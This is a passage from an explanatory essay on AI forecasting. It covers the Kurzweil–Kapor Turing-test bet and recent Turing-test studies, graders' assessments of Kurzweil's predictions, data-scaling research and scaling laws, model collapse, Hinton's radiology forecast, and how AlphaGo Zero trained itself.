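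The discrepancy matters because Stanford is the first point on a trend he often describes, in which the experts' estimate fell to fifty years by 2006 and to twenty or thirty by 2017. His figure for 2006 is doubtful too. At the Dartmouth anniversary conference he refers to, 41 percent of those polled answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent answered "never". The experts' estimates later moved closer to his, but it is not known how far apart they were at the start.

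### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor gives the forecast a precise test. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) names the Electronic Frontier Foundation as the beneficiary if Kapor wins and Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that people understand one another partly because they have bodies, feelings and a lifetime of experience, and that a machine without these would slip up under questioning.

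The rules appear in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee consisting of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may lie about their life. The computer must then pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
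- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

If the judges could not distinguish the computer from the people and ranked the candidates at random, the computer would pass the ranking test with a probability of only 9/16, as would a real person in its place. One failed trial would therefore be weak evidence that a machine fell short. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee may disagree about the result.

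### Turing tests since 2014

The first widely reported "pass" came in June 2014, when the program Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil tried the program and published its feeble answers. He did not claim to have won the bet, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

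Later claims have been much stronger. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran a series of tests in which people chatted briefly with a human or a machine and decided which it was. In Jones and Bergen (2023), *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but worse than people. The gap between GPT-4 and people was smaller in Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a stricter format, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is human.

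| Year | System | How often judges called it human | How often they called real people human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, playing a persona | 73% | 27% |

In the last test, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. Without those instructions, it won only 36 percent of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations, describes a study in which 284 participants each completed eight five-minute rounds. Participants who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. PNAS published the work in 2026. In Rao (2026), *AI has passed the Turing test*, Jones calls the test a "game about lying for the models".

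Five-minute tests fall far short of two hours. The closest to a long test is in Segersven and Henttonen (2026), *Cultural Competence in Context*. They ran 36 games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They expected it to fail because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Instead, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose wrongly and three were unsure.

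The games were less probing than their length suggests, because judges asked an average of about five questions while also answering another judge's questions. The sample was also so small that judges who were right twice as often as they were wrong could plausibly have produced a result this close to chance. Many judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, and judges did worse than chance when they relied on language. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings.

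Kapor would have expected that. An earlier test with rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, supports him more clearly, because the model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. But in the Finnish games, judges gained no advantage by looking for signs that the writer had a body and physical surroundings, though they tried this only 14 times.

Spoken conversation is harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges who listened to recorded dialogues were correct about 73 percent of the time. The bet uses only text, so this result doesn't count in Kapor's favor.

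In late 2026 the bet is still open, and nobody appears to have held a session under its rules. In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). Kurzweil stands by 2029 and, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, thinks the date may even be conservative. He has a good chance of winning. A machine that passes a test of five minutes or five questions may still contradict itself in the second hour, but current models are much better than the ones that Jones and Bergen tested.

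### Kurzweil grades himself

The 2029 forecast is one of hundreds. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and in 2010 Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions twice. In January he counted 108 and called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94 percent. By October he had divided the same set into 147 predictions and called 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. He still quotes the resulting total of 86 percent correct or essentially correct.

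Kurzweil defends the "essentially correct" category with a hypothetical about his bet with Kapor. If a computer failed the Turing test in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own vision would have been right, since his critics say he is off by decades or centuries. His argument is reasonable for judging who better understood the direction of technology. But a forecast that is off by four years is not much use to someone deciding when to launch a product, and Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time his own inventions.

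He also argued in 2010 that a near miss should count because he had made the predictions by decade, not by year. In an interview with Fortune (2017), however, he boasted that 78 percent had been right "exactly to the year". (He named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.)

One of Kurzweil's most successful forecasts, made in his 1990 book, was that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997. The forecast was impressive given that Simon's had missed by thirty years. Kurzweil also correctly predicted a worldwide network that would give people access to libraries and databases from portable computers.

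John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, was less impressed by the network forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he pointed out that the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Rennie mainly complained that Kurzweil's forecasts had loopholes. In 2005 Kurzweil had said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be so small. This was false if read literally, and if it only meant that people would carry small digital devices, it was already true when he said it.

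### Volunteers grade the same book

Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out the misses and ignored everything else. Stuart Armstrong, who also graded Dreyfus in a study of early AI predictions, met this objection in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) by having volunteers grade the whole set of 172 predictions he had extracted for 2009. They marked each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers replied to him directly, and one of them graded all 172. Others took part through Youtopia, a website for volunteer work.

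Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, his call for volunteers, describes 105 predictions in random order and the same five grades. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 grades. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

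| Graders | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

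Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. He thought even 30 percent accuracy was much better than chance, but when readers asked what chance would be, he had no good answer. Random statements about the future are almost always false, while an ordinary well-informed person would get many predictions right. A fair comparison would need predictions that other people made in 1999 about the same subjects.

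The volunteers were also imperfect graders. They came largely from an internet forum, and some may not have known which gadgets were on sale. Several companies sold glasses that project images into the eye, for example, but a grader who had never heard of them would mark that prediction false. The two groups' scores for 2009 differ by 12 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much the score depends on the grader. But even the more generous group gave Kurzweil less than half the score he gave himself, so this kind of ignorance would have to be very common to explain the gap.

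### How the wording and the counting move the score

Much of the disagreement comes from vague words such as "common". Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and marked this correct. On the same page he cited a forecast that chips made with one of the main stacking methods would make up 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and cited a jacket with pockets for gadgets as evidence. He also predicted that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get near a dozen, and expected extra processor cores to make up the rest.

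Partial credit also raises the scores. The volunteers' score for 2019 is 12 percent if only "true" counts, 24 percent if "weakly true" counts too, and almost 30 percent if the five grades earn 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0 points. Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions for 2009 gives 78 percent if only fully correct predictions count, 86 percent if near misses count too, and 92 percent if partly correct predictions also earn half a point each.

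A grader also has to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The passage gets half marks if it is counted as two predictions and none if it is counted as one, even though the correct half only says that most local roads would stay the same. A forecaster can raise their score by adding safe predictions, such as Kurzweil's highest-rated one for 2019, that the underclass would still be an issue.

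Finally, many of the predictions rest on the same assumptions. In the 2019 grading, every volunteer marked the same five predictions false, and all five concerned virtual reality, from telephone calls with three-dimensional images to convincing artificial touch. Kurzweil's one big mistake about virtual reality therefore produced at least five false predictions. Similarly, he was right that computers would get smaller and cheaper, and this made several of his other predictions true.

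A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n predictions each have a correlation of ρ with every other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 147 predictions and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. For a forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time, the typical chance error in the score rises from about 3 percentage points to 13. This cannot explain the difference between 86 and 42 percent, because both figures describe the same predictions. It does mean that neither figure is a precise measure of Kurzweil's skill.

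The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made are probably more informative than the total. A reader of Armstrong's results noted that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, which he had expected by 2009, were in wide use by 2019. Many of his failed predictions also depended on millions of people buying and using a product daily, while his bet with Kapor depends on one machine convincing three judges. His record on wearable computers and virtual reality is therefore a poor guide to whether he will win.

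## Learning from large data sets, 2001–2026

Engineers got speech recognition and machine translation to work well largely by training systems on far more recorded speech and translated text than anyone had when Kurzweil made his forecasts in 1999. Some researchers had already concluded from such progress that collecting data generally helps more than inventing methods.

### More data or better methods

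In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested the effect of larger data sets on a small problem, choosing between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Researchers usually compared methods for this task on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained four methods, one of them a perceptron, on up to a billion words. Every tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by a similar amount, and none of the four had levelled off at a billion words. Letting the methods vote, a standard refinement, improved accuracy with small training sets but slightly reduced it with the largest.

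The training data could run to a billion words because nobody had to label it by hand. Edited text already contains the right word, so a program can blank it out and use it as the answer.

In their 2009 essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They also explained why translation had advanced further than some tasks that look easier, such as marking the grammar of a sentence. People translate documents every day for their own reasons, which produces millions of matched inputs and outputs, but hardly anyone needs a sentence's grammar marked, so few such examples exist. Kurzweil makes much the same point when he worries about fields without a billion examples.

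The slogan has limits. Banko and Brill's problem has only two or three possible answers, and the neighbouring words usually settle which is right. A single perceptron unit cannot learn exclusive-or, however much data it is trained on.

To separate the effects of data and model design, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on combinations of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. But models this small train on only a fraction of a large collection, so the gain from newer data probably came more from better text selection than from a larger amount of text. Filtering text well is itself a method, which makes the contrast that Halevy and his colleagues drew between data and methods less clear.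 The experiment is also limited by its tests, which were mostly easy multiple-choice questions.

### ImageNet

Unlike translated texts, pictures rarely come with the correct answer for a program to learn from. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who later led Stanford's AI laboratory, set out to have pictures labelled by hand. *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) describes the result, a free database called ImageNet with more than 14 million labelled images. From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on part of it. The organisers supplied about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, and each team's program made five guesses at the category of each new picture. The error rate is the share of new pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

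| Year | Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner, a deep network | 15.3% |
| 2014 | Winner, a deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Winner, Microsoft's residual network | 3.6% |

Two of Geoffrey Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. It had 60 million weights and trained for about six days on two graphics cards. Parloff wrote that it was almost twice as accurate as its nearest competitor, but this overstates the gap. It was about 85 percent accurate and the competitor about 74 percent, so it made about two-fifths fewer errors. That was still a far bigger improvement than in any earlier year of the contest, and it changed the minds of many researchers who had given up on neural networks.

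Extra data explains little of the winning margin in the 2012 ImageNet contest, although people often cite the contest as proof that data matters most. The winning entry used more ImageNet pictures than the contest supplied, but with the contest's pictures alone, Krizhevsky's team still had an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Most of the difference therefore came from the method and the computing power behind it. The method did need a large data set, because a network with 60 million weights can memorise a small one. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found even 1.2 million pictures too few, so they made more by cropping and mirroring them.

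The ImageNet results also count against a literal reading of Kurzweil's motto. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, the only person who trained seriously for the contest, had an error rate of 5.1 percent on a sample of the pictures. Networks beat that in 2015 with about a million labelled examples, far fewer than a billion. The comparison favoured the networks, because few people can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. When Google researchers trained networks on 300 million loosely labelled pictures in 2017, results kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pictures. More examples helped at every stage, and there was no threshold at which networks began to do well.

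### Text as its own answer key

Progress on language seemed to depend on labelled data. In 2016 Parloff wrote that learning from unlabelled data "remains uncracked". In his MIT lecture of January 2018, Kurzweil said his team at Google had tried its system on school reading tests. It did very well on the first-grade test and about average on the second-grade test, but the third-grade test needed too much common sense. He could not get around the chicken-and-egg problem of labelling sentences with their meaning.

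The way out was to extend Banko and Brill's trick to every word. A program shows the network the start of a text, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The text itself contains the right answer. Suppose it reads "The dog ran into the road and the driver braked", and the network gave "braked" a probability of 0.2. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

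−ln 0.2 = 1.61

Backpropagation adjusts the weights so that "braked" becomes more likely. At a probability of 0.4, the loss would be 0.92. A page of 500 words supplies about 500 labelled examples without manual annotation.

Predicting words well takes many kinds of knowledge. Completing "The capital of Norway is" takes geography, and completing "She left the ice in the sun, and an hour later it had" takes some physics. The network has to develop internal representations that improve its predictions, but it doesn't need labels that give the meaning of each sentence.

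In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and in the early 2000s Yoshua Bengio's group trained a neural network to predict the next word. But by early 2018 nobody had convincingly shown that a network trained this way on enough text would become good at other tasks. OpenAI showed much of this in June 2018, less than five months after Kurzweil's lecture. It trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly on labelled examples for each of twelve tests, and the model beat specialised systems on nine of them.

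The books came to somewhat under a billion words. If every predicted word counts as an example, Kurzweil's motto fits language much better than pictures, though probably by coincidence. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens and could then learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Kurzweil had called learning from a few examples "kind of the remaining advantage of humans". GPT-3 had some of that ability, but only after training on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

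### Whether language needed a hierarchy

Kurzweil thought the missing labels were one reason to build networks as a hierarchy, as he believed the neocortex was. At MIT he gave two other reasons: the world is itself hierarchical, and people could look inside each module to see why the system had given its answer. His team of about 45 had built such a model, which represented each word, and then each sentence, as a list of numbers. Gmail used it for Smart Reply, which suggests three short answers to an email.

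Smart Reply worked, but a different design, the transformer, became dominant in the field. Other researchers at Google had published it seven months before the lecture. A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens, and the trained weights determine how much it takes from each. Engineers do not specify where phrases begin or end, or build separate modules for words and sentences.

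BERT, a Google transformer that learned by filling in missing words, developed something like a hierarchy anyway. In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues found that information about parts of speech was easiest to read from its lower layers, and information about who did what to whom from higher ones. Kurzweil therefore had a point about how language is organised, but he was wrong that engineers had to build the organisation in. Transformers also lacked the benefits he hoped for, since they needed more examples than earlier networks and their answers are still hard to explain.

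### The scaling laws

Once text supplied its own labels, researchers could measure how much each additional batch helped. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found in 2020 that the loss falls along a smooth curve as networks, data and computing grow. The best-known formula for such a curve, called a scaling law, comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

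L is the average loss per token on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

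Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.0835 and its data penalty 0.1632, so its predicted loss is 1.9367. Doubling the data multiplies the data penalty by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, and lowers the predicted loss to 1.9079. This is equivalent to reducing the uncertainty from a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.7. The next doubling would reduce the loss by 18 percent less than this one.

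Researchers have corrected the fitted scaling laws twice. Kaplan's group had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the network 5.5 times as large but to add only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow about equally. They showed this by training Chinchilla with about as much computing as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. Hoffmann's team attributed the discrepancy to Kaplan's group not adjusting the training schedule to the length of each run. Later researchers found that it also arose because Kaplan's group had left some weights out of its count, which matters a lot in small networks.

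In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI then found a mistake in Hoffmann's formula. They reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and could not reproduce the fit, because the fitting program had stopped too early. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Their own fit has A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a network of Chinchilla's size, the two versions compare as follows:

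| Fit | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Loss with twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's team, 2022 | 1.6900 | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.9367 | 1.9079 |
| Besiroglu's team, 2024 | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 | 1.9570 |

The two formulas give similar totals, but the corrected one predicts about 40 percent less benefit from a second 1.4 trillion tokens of text.

### Which skills appear when

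Scaling laws have forecast loss well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It is much harder to predict what a model with a given loss can do.

AI skills can seem to arrive suddenly partly because steady improvement at each step of a task can sharply raise the chance of completing it. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.5 that is about one try in a thousand, at 0.7 it is 3 percent, and at 0.9 it is 35 percent. A forecaster who knew the number of steps and p could predict the rise, but nobody knows either for a task like proving theorems.

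OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the clearest figures. The company measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code, so the numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose only from 37 to 47 percent over that range.

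The company acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which skill would appear at which number. It expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, so the forecast would be hard to grade.

### Would text run out?

If every improvement needs a multiple of the previous amount of text, the supply may run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast. They estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to train on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

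They expected it so soon because training sets were growing quickly. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, a fiftyfold rise in four years, or about 2.7 times a year. At that rate, another twentyfold rise, to 300 trillion, would take about three years.

The 2022 forecast was too early, for reasons given in the revision. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be about as useful as books, which greatly increased the supply of good text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues also found in 2023 that a network can be trained on the same text up to four times with almost no loss of benefit. The revised forecast cannot be graded yet because its window has only just opened and the leading companies keep their training data secret.

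Sutskever, by then one of the field's most influential researchers, said more bluntly in a December 2024 talk that the world had reached "peak data". He also said that the current form of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end.

Developers responded partly by using models to generate training text. In 2023, Microsoft trained its phi-1 model on filtered code from the web and about a billion tokens of textbook material that GPT-3.5 had written. The model had only 1.3 billion weights but solved half the problems in a standard programming test. Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in cleaner styles, and found that training on the originals and rewrites together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. When solutions can be checked automatically, developers can also generate problems and solutions, and keep only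 the correct solutions.

### Model collapse

Kurzweil warned that a system learning from a simulator can be only as good as the simulator. The same concern applies to synthetic text, because a language model simulates human writing imperfectly and a model trained on its output will inherit its mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper and found a decline they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained a new model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

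In a simple example of this mechanism, a researcher draws 100 measurements from a bell curve, calculates their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and then draws 100 new measurements from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Each round reduces the variance by 1 percent on average, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. The expected variance is 37 percent of the original after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 1 percent after 500. In text, rare words and unusual facts disappear first.

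The experiment threw away the human text after the first round, which no developer has a reason to do. When Shumailov's team kept 10 percent of the original data, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that in practice synthetic text piles up next to the human text. In a simple model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow with every generation. If the data accumulate instead, the error after n generations is proportional to

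1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the original error. They found the same contrast in language models. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues answered that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, which is a milder failure than talking about jackrabbits but would still matter to a developer.

Phi-1 and Maini's rewritten pages could work even though Shumailov's models degraded, because filtering, rewriting human pages and checking answers all bring in information from outside the model. Unselected model output adds no information about the world, and enough of it dilutes the data that does.

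### The loss figures of 2026

Neither peak data nor model collapse stopped pretraining from improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

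The sharp bend probably exaggerates the underlying change. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the company's president described a March 2026 model as two years of research arriving at once. Part of the speed-up would then come from a backlog of earlier research. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and computing, and automation to a smaller extent, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.06 a year.

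The measurements may also be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Neither point seems enough to explain the improvement after February. Microsoft got 0.819 for its own model using the same test and the same tokens, so at least one other company has reached a similar score.

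The slow years were not slow for AI in general. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December 2026. The loss, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives his comparison of OpenAI models on a general index of capability:

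| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three predict text equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up around the time models began to reason at length, with more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer. One of its four measures, which allowed only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Recent reinforcement learning had not targeted those conditions.

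The worry about running out of data was reasonable for text prediction but was a poor guide to AI progress overall. When text prediction stalled, progress came mainly from practice, and by 2026 both were improving.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

The success of ImageNet led Hinton to make a specific forecast about jobs. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The forecast is easier to grade than most because it includes dates, a profession and a recommendation. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026.

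Hinton had reasons for confidence. Hospitals hold millions of scans, each with a written report that can serve as a rough label. Two months earlier, Parloff had reported that the start-up Enlitic claimed to outperform four radiologists at classifying lung nodules. But American clinics had used software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms since the late 1990s, and in 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found, in records of more than 300,000 women, that it had not made diagnosis more accurate. Hinton could fairly have discounted this as evidence of how well deep networks would read scans, because the software was older and cruder, but it was better evidence of how far a good laboratory result can be from usefulness in a clinic.

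He was partly right about images. In 2017 a Stanford network trained on about 100,000 chest X-rays detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which reported its detection results in 2025. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists in the software group detected 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings.

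Job prospects for radiologists improved instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned on average 48 percent more than in 2015. By 2025, regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology.

Each product does only a small part of a radiologist's job. A network that detects pneumonia does not detect a broken rib, and a radiologist has to look for both. Networks also did worse at hospitals whose images they had not been trained on. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia network that scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At another hospital it scored 0.82. The network had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and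 pneumonia was far more common at one of the training hospitals than at the other. Training on a hundred thousand images did not prevent this, because the misleading clue was in all of them.

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images and much of the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. Someone must also take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. And when reading gets faster, hospitals can order more scans. If software halved the reading time and nothing else changed, each radiologist would save 18 percent of the working day, but a 22 percent rise in scans and the related work would take up all the time saved.

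Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This fairly describes his forecast, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which was about people's careers. American radiologists train for five years after medical school. If programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2017, the first missing class would have been due to finish in 2022, and by the end of 2026 the country would have lost five classes, or about 5,000 radiologists.

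## Simulated practice in games and mathematics, 2016–2026

A Go program that picks up a bad habit usually loses games because of it, and the rules determine who lost. Kurzweil's argument depends on this kind of feedback, but the pneumonia network's training did not penalise its misleading shortcut.

### How AlphaGo used human games

Kurzweil's account of AlphaGo differs from DeepMind's papers on several points. He writes that DeepMind first trained the program on a million moves, but Silver (2016) gives the number as 30 million positions, taken from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play one another. After this training, the network predicted the human player's move 57.0 percent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program.

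AlphaGo's self-play data was also limited. The version DeepMind published used 30 million more positions, each from a different self-play game, to train a second network that estimated who was winning. DeepMind had also used self-play to improve the network that suggested moves. The improved network played better on its own, but the original, trained only on human moves, guided AlphaGo's search better, perhaps because people consider a wider variety of moves. The program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 therefore still relied heavily on human games, and its success could not show that generated examples are enough.

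### AlphaGo Zero's loop

DeepMind ran the cleaner experiment in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and never saw a human game. Its training repeated four steps:

1. A network looks at a position and outputs a probability P for every move, along with a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.
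2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, and arrives at better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program plays a move chosen from the improved probabilities and continues like this to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner.
4. The network retrains on positions from recent games. For each one, it learns to predict the search's probabilities and the eventual winner.

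The search does not try every move to a fixed depth, as the early chess programs did. From each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of times the search has already tried that move, Q is the average estimate of the positions it led to, and c is a constant that controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, spread over three moves:

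| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 16 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The search tries B next because it has hardly examined B, although A has done better so far. If B keeps leading to good positions, its Q rises and the search visits it more often. If B receives 900 of the 1,600 visits, the network learns to give it a probability of 56 percent in that position instead of 10 percent.

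At first the network's estimates are useless, so the search gives reliable results only near the end of a game, where it can reach a final score. Once the network can evaluate late positions, the search can use those estimates to evaluate slightly earlier ones, and so on back towards the opening. To avoid generating data with a worse player, DeepMind had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far and switched to it only if it won more than 55 percent.

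### What the experiment showed

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips against the older program's 48. A larger network trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

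| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Version that beat Fan Hui, 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

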